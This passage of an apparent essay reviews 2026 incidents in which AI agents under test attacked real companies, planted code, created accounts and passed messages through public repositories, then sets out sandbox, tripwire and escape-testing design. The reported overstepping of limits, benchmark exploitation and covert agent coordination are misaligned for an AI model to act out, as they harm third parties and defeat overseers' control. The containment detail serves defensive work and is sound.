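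Google's case became public in September. According to press reports that Willison quotes, Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May. It guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. It stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google had known since July but disclosed the incidents only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that the model had caused no harm.

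Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached the public internet through a misconfigured Irregular environment. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real site.

Four developers therefore had incidents in tests run by the same contractor. The tests provide little evidence about whether these models could break a working sandbox, because no working network boundary was in place. The incidents show how much the developers relied on an assumption that nobody had checked. Trying to open an outside website from inside the environment before each test would probably have revealed the open connections.

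### The UK government's test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could work as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise involving several models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

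Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The comparison is rough because most of the actions came from one long, connected series. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the task. But AISI saw similar behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so tasks that seemed impossible can't be the whole explanation.

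No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but was not meant to protect anyone on the internet. On July 28, three days after the activity began, an alert about unusual outgoing traffic revealed the problem, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this incident separately from the company's own because the internet access was deliberate. AISI paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work around October 1 with tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

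| Incident | How the models reached the internet | Did they break a boundary to get there? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in the shared package service | Yes | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later linked it to its own tests |
| Anthropic, four incidents | A connection left open by mistake | No | Anthropic searched its old transcripts |
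| Meta | A connection left open by mistake | No | Meta confirmed a press report |
| Google, three companies | An Irregular test; cause not reported | Not reported | Google confirmed it when a newspaper asked |
| AISI | Access granted on purpose | No | An alert about outgoing traffic |

The list is probably incomplete. Willison's later entries describe OpenAI agents that had permission to browse the web for research tasks and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Outside researchers reported this in September, and then reported a previously undisclosed attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, along with failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended activity by its agents, including,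 according to the New York Times, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

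## Can a tool-using model be contained, and how should its sandbox be built and tested?

The 2026 incidents are new cases of a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data on. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's income, and the program's author might want that information.

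Some of the leaks Lampson described are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the author can read. Others use parts of the system that nobody designed for communication. A program can alternate between heavy and light computation, and another program on the same computer can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called this a covert channel. Interference from other programs makes the signal less reliable, but the sender can repeat it until the message gets through.

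Covert channels are often slow, which limits what they can carry. At an illustrative rate of one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to leak, and 10 megabytes of source code would take about two and a half years. A designer might therefore accept such a channel in a sandbox that holds only the source code, but not in one that holds the key.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. If that is too restrictive, every untrusted program it calls must also be confined. OpenAI's test environment broke this second rule in July 2026 because its agents could call a package mirror that OpenAI had not confined.

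### Why useful tools leave channels open

An agent is harder to confine than a tax program because it does most of its work by calling other programs. Even an agent that only fixes a date test has to exchange commands and output with the model, fetch packages and return a changed file. Each of these channels can also carry hidden data. The changed file could conceal a password, and the package name in a request could encode a message.

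Persistent agents find channels that a designer would probably not list. Once OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, they used a public screenshot service to display data from other sites, then read the text from the image. Closing every channel would also remove most of the agent's usefulness. The practical questions are which channels the task needs, how much data each can carry, and how much work the agent could no longer do if the others were closed.

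*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) considers how to contain a system that might actively try to escape. It predates coding agents and concerns an artificial general intelligence, able to do most mental work about as well as a person, being tested in a laboratory. It divides containment into seven subproblems: modeling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, controlling what sensitive information the AI learns, allowing for human weaknesses, setting tripwires (hidden alarms), and making the containment degrade gracefully, so that one failed part doesn't bring down the rest.

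Much of this list still applies. Babcock and colleagues feared that a researcher who found a container too restrictive would break something important to get around it, and users of coding agents now switch off sandboxes for the same reason. Babcock and colleagues also searched public vulnerability records and found recent critical flaws in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at. They therefore recommended combining different kinds of mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not open the others.

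An air gap, which physically disconnects a computer from every outside network, doesn't stop the system under test from falsifying its results, disabling its monitors or making hardware changes that outlast the test. A disconnected machine therefore still needs internal boundaries, for example between the agent and the program that grades it.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil considered intelligence "inherently impossible to control", and the writer Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run. Babcock and colleagues, who quote both, agreed that containment was not a long-term solution. They wanted containers so that developers could safely test systems while working on ones that share human values or accept correction.

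The July incident offers some support for this modest aim, since OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet even though it had root on its virtual machine. But one blocked attempt doesn't show how long that boundary would have held.

### How much isolation to choose

On August 20, 2026, after several of the incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organizations that run highly autonomous agents. The NCSC advises them to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs and what risk they will accept. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes two four-level scales that can help with the next step. The network scale starts at unrestricted access and ends at no external network, with a locally hosted model. The computing scale starts with an agent that shares a machine with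 other work, without isolation, and ends with dedicated hardware.

An agent that sends what it reads to a vendor's model is never fully disconnected, so the strictest level of network isolation requires a locally hosted model. The NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly risky work.

If an agent needs outside connections, the NCSC recommends denying everything by default and allowing only what the task requires. Where an allowlist is too coarse, a proxy that can interpret the service's requests can hold unusual ones for a person to approve. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency also advises separating the environment where the agent's commands run, the supporting infrastructure, and the servers that run the model from one another where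 possible. An agent that takes over the machine running its commands must then cross another boundary to reach the model or the shared services.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to identify an agent's traffic, for instance by looking up its IP address. This would help a company like Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose model had attacked it. It would help less if the agents sent their traffic through someone else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did.

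Earlier joint guidance from Australian, American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies is more cautious about agents in general. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes its advice to plan for unexpected behavior, "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is sound advice for an agent with access to a production database. On a developer's laptop, efficiency also affects security, because developers will turn off a sandbox that slows their work too much.

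### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Two separate layers limit the code's network access, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. If an agent escapes the virtual machine and defeats the sandbox's network rules, the cluster's rules still restrict it.

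The two layers have to be independent to be worth having. If both read their approved destinations from the same file, one wrong line would let traffic through both. This is the problem of shared causes discussed earlier for nested sandboxes.

OpenAI is also trying to prevent agents from changing the boundary itself. On July 19, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. A firewall is of little use if an agent can have the cloud provider open a new way in, so permission to change the network has to stay outside any system the agent might take over.

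The shared services needed the most attention because the agents had escaped through one of them. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory, the package mirror, from this research environment. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads can still contact. It bars those workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, but lets some use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages.

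Fetching a stored copy of a page is safer than fetching the live page because the request doesn't leave the company. But OpenAI lets some lower-risk workloads use the same service to fetch live pages. Unless OpenAI runs separate instances of the service for these workloads and for those limited to stored copies, an agent that took over the service could use its internet connection, much as agents used Artifactory's.

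For companies that need a mirror, the most important part of GitLab's advice on package proxies, described earlier, seems to be limiting what the mirror can contact. Blocking individual functions is less reliable. OpenAI did this in its July rebuild, and agents soon got out through a different flaw.

A package mirror that can contact only public registries still gives agents a channel to the outside, because anyone with an account can upload packages to many of them. Agents at OpenAI uploaded software to an outside registry and got Artifactory to store it under the name of a trusted benchmark image. OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. Using a fixed set of packages, copied in beforehand, would remove this channel but would be less convenient.

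### Monitoring and shutdown

OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines and alerts for unusual traffic. It is also expanding its use of models to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the work.

This reverses the default that failed in June, when staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection knowing how this attack worked, and a different kind of attack might be harder to recognize.

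Responding within an hour would have been useful against the agents that took about 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but not at PocketOS, which lost its production database in nine seconds. Organizations therefore have to prevent irreversible actions, usually by withholding the permission to perform them.

The NCSC advises that operators should always be able to "pull the plug", and Turner notes that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. Operators also need to cut its network access and its link to the model. Programs the agent started can keep running after the model stops, and accounts it created can remain active. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. A shutdown plan should therefore include revoking credentials and rebuilding affected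 machines.

### A developer's laptop

The developer with the failing date test wants to protect the SSH key, other personal files and the company's production systems, and still get the test fixed today. NVIDIA considers the primary threat to coding agents to be prompt injection through outside material, such as a repository's Git history. Malicious packages are a threat too. An agent fixing an ordinary bug is unlikely to spend days looking for a flaw in the hypervisor, so dedicated hardware would be excessive.

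A reasonable setup runs the whole agent, including the harness, in a microVM with a fresh Git clone of the project. The agent can change anything in the clone, become root and start the test database through a private Docker daemon. A proxy outside the microVM lets the agent contact the model's provider, the registries the project uses and one code repository. The proxy attaches the credentials for these services, and the repository credential permits changes only to a separate branch.

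The agent cannot reach anything else, including the home directory, the host's Docker socket, the SSH agent, the company's internal network and all other websites. The agent has no production credentials.

| Layer | What it would catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM with a cloned project | A build script that looks for the SSH key; an agent that deletes the wrong folder | A flaw in the hypervisor or its device software |
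| Private Docker daemon | A request to mount the host's disk | Damage to the clone and the test database |
| Filtering proxy | Uploads and name lookups to unapproved sites | Data hidden in requests to approved sites |
| Proxy that attaches credentials | Theft of the real tokens; uploads to a stranger's account | Misuse of whatever the tokens permit |
| Import through Git, after review | Planted hooks and replaced interpreters, which Git leaves behind | Harmful code that the reviewer misses |

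To stop uploads to a stranger's account, the proxy has to inspect traffic to the model's provider and replace the access key. The developer should review the changes in a viewer that ignores the project's settings.

This setup makes some work harder. The microVM runs Linux, so an agent on a Mac can't build or test a Mac application in it. Working on a clone has the drawbacks described earlier, such as missing local settings and having to import changes. Someone also has to decide whether to allow each new website. An older laptop may not have enough memory to spare for the microVM.

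A developer who can't accept these drawbacks could use a process sandbox that blocks reading outside the workspace, blocks Unix sockets and won't start if a component is missing. This would still stop the malicious build script from reading the SSH key, but a file planted in the project could run outside the sandbox.

### A high-risk cyber evaluation

An organization that measures how well a model can attack computers must expect the model to attack the test environment too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers such tests, including those run with the model's own safeguards switched off. It warns against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards to manage the risk. Organizations should first work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should also make any credentials short-lived and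 easy to revoke.

An agent that has to attack a target should get a new virtual machine for each run, on hardware that the organization uses for nothing else. The agent may reach that target, a read-only set of tools and packages prepared beforehand, and a narrow channel for submitting its answer. The harness runs on a different machine. It sends the model's commands into the virtual machine and brings back the output, so the virtual machine needs no route to the model.

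The setup blocks access to the internet, external DNS lookups, the metadata service, the cloud provider's control plane and every other run. Anything two agents share is read-only, so they have no obvious place to leave each other messages. The whole environment runs in a separate cloud account or laboratory network and contains no credentials for the organization's other systems.

| Layer | What it would catch | What could still get through |
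|---|---|---|
| New virtual machine for each run | A container escape; files left behind for a later run | An unknown flaw in the hypervisor |
| Network rules at the sandbox | Direct connections, name lookups and requests to the metadata service | An agent that has taken control of the host |
| Separate firewall around the cluster | Connections from a compromised host; a mistake in the sandbox's own rules | An agent that can change the firewall's settings |
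| Read-only packages with no outside connection | The route that OpenAI's agents took through Artifactory | A malicious package that was already in the set |
| Dedicated hardware and a separate account | Theft of production credentials; damage to other systems | Slow covert channels between runs on the same hardware |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Scanning, unusual traffic and an escape in progress | Damage done before anyone responds |

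Programs outside the sandbox read the narrow answer channel and the agent's records, so the harness should treat everything that comes out as untrusted text. It should also keep its own log outside the virtual machine and never run or open a file that the agent produced.

The greatest drawback of disconnecting an agent from the internet is that the test becomes less realistic. A human attacker can search the web, download tools and read about newly published flaws. A disconnected agent can't, so its score may understate what the model could do with a connection. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason. Its staff reacted to the alarm within minutes, but the unauthorized activity had already gone on for three days.

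After that incident, AISI reconsidered the design of its evaluations as well as their network controls. Testers could make a similar compromise by running most tests offline and using a few connected tests only for questions that need them. Staff would need to watch the connected tests in real time. The NCSC suggests starting with experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

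Preparation also takes longer, because staff have to collect every package in advance and check that each task can be solved without a connection. An impossible task can push an agent to look for a way out. A small research group may not be able to afford dedicated machines and separate monitoring. It could rent an isolated environment, but it would then have to verify the contractor's work, since connections can be left open, as they were in Irregular's tests.

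### Attempts that ought to fail

The simplest way to test a sandbox is to run a small program where the agent's commands run and have it try each action on a list of forbidden ones. The sandbox passes only if every attempt fails. On the laptop, the program would try to read a file in the home directory, contact Docker's daemon through its socket and over the network, look up an unapproved domain name, and connect to an unapproved site by both name and IP address. For the cyber evaluation, it would also try to reach the metadata service, the cloud provider's controls and another run's files.

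A connection from inside the sandbox can fail simply because the site is offline, so the tester should repeat each attempt from outside, where it should succeed. It is also worth switching off the proxy or removing a required component to see whether the sandbox fails open, meaning that traffic then flows freely.

Some tests have to continue after the agent's command ends. To check whether host programs trust files the agent has written, the tester can have the agent plant an editor task that creates a harmless marker file, then open the project on the host as a developer normally would. If the marker appears on the host, a malicious task could run there too.

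Shutdown also needs testing. Under the Australian guidance, organizations should test emergency procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A rehearsal could measure the time from the alarm to the last network packet and check that the agent's credentials no longer work.

OpenAI notes that security gaps can arise from seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. For example, one team might approve a new package server, and another might later connect that server to the internet. Neither looks like a change to the sandbox, so the sandbox's owner may not think to test it again. An automatic test should therefore attempt every action on the forbidden list after each update to the sandbox, its host or any service it can contact. High-risk evaluations should also repeat the test before every run, because an open connection can do far more harm than a short delay.

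### Tripwires and automated attacks

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that the environment for testing a security agent must be more secure than the target it has to attack. Otherwise, breaking the environment may be the easier way to get a good score. They cite an audit in which agents, encouraged to look for weaknesses in the tests, exploited benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench with a 100% success rate. An agent that gets better at finding flaws in the target also gets better at finding flaws in the test, because both take the same skill.

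Let T be the effort needed to solve the task and E the effort needed to break the environment. An agent that wants only a high score, and can judge both, will attack the environment whenever E < T. If the task is impossible, T is infinite, and no sandbox is secure enough to deter the agent. Testers therefore need to do more than strengthen the sandbox. They also have to remove broken tasks or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

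The rule is also hard to meet when the target is very secure. Testers who ask a model to break a leading hypervisor can't rely on that same hypervisor to contain the model, and may need disconnected hardware. An agent that respects its limits won't take an easier route even when one exists, but Abdelnabi and colleagues are right that testers shouldn't depend on this when measuring skill at breaking rules.

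One recommended safeguard is the canary, a random value hidden where an agent doing its task properly has no need to look. If a canary turns up in the agent's answer, the agent has crossed a boundary and its score is invalid. A decoy credential can give an earlier warning by raising an alarm as soon as anyone uses it. Placing a different value behind each layer would also show which layer failed.

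The agent should not be able to find out where the tripwires are. Babcock and colleagues suggested using boundaries inside the container to keep a system from disabling its tripwires or learning their details. A capable agent may still recognise a decoy used as a tripwire if it looks too convenient, or escape by a route that has no tripwires. An alert is strong evidence of an escape, but the absence of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

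Testers can automate the search for escape routes the designers missed by giving a strong model the sandbox's settings, telling it to get out and paying for many attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using the amount spent as a rough measure of security. For example, if an agent has spent $10,000 without breaking the sandbox, testers might consider the sandbox secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. The researchers stress that this is "not a guarantee".

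The attacking model needs its own outer boundary in case it escapes the sandbox being tested, like the virtual machines around SandboxEscapeBench's containers. The results should include the worst run as well as the average, since a single escape can cause harm and the same agent can behave quite differently from one run to the next. OpenAI plans to use its own models for this kind of testing and to make it more continuous and autonomous.

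### Why a passed test is not a proof

Even a large number of failed attacks leaves room for an escape. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of seeing no escapes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 failed attempts, the true escape rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would result in about 300 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape. That would cost $30,000 at $1 per attempt, or $300 million if each attempt had a $10,000 budget.

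The formula also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so later agents started with the earlier ones' knowledge. A hundred separate attempts by single agents are weak evidence of how a sandbox will hold up against a hundred agents that can leave one another notes. A sandbox that will hold groups of agents should be tested with groups.

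A clean result also becomes less informative with age, as researchers discover new flaws, settings change, and a stronger model replaces the one tested. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the problem to collections of sample attacks from the 1990s, which researchers used for more than a decade to test intrusion detectors although they were obsolete within two years. Even if a sandbox contained last year's best model, it needs to be retested with the current one.

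A tester who had tried OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory on July 6 with the same requests that failed for the agents would have recorded the route to the internet as closed, but an agent got through less than two days later.
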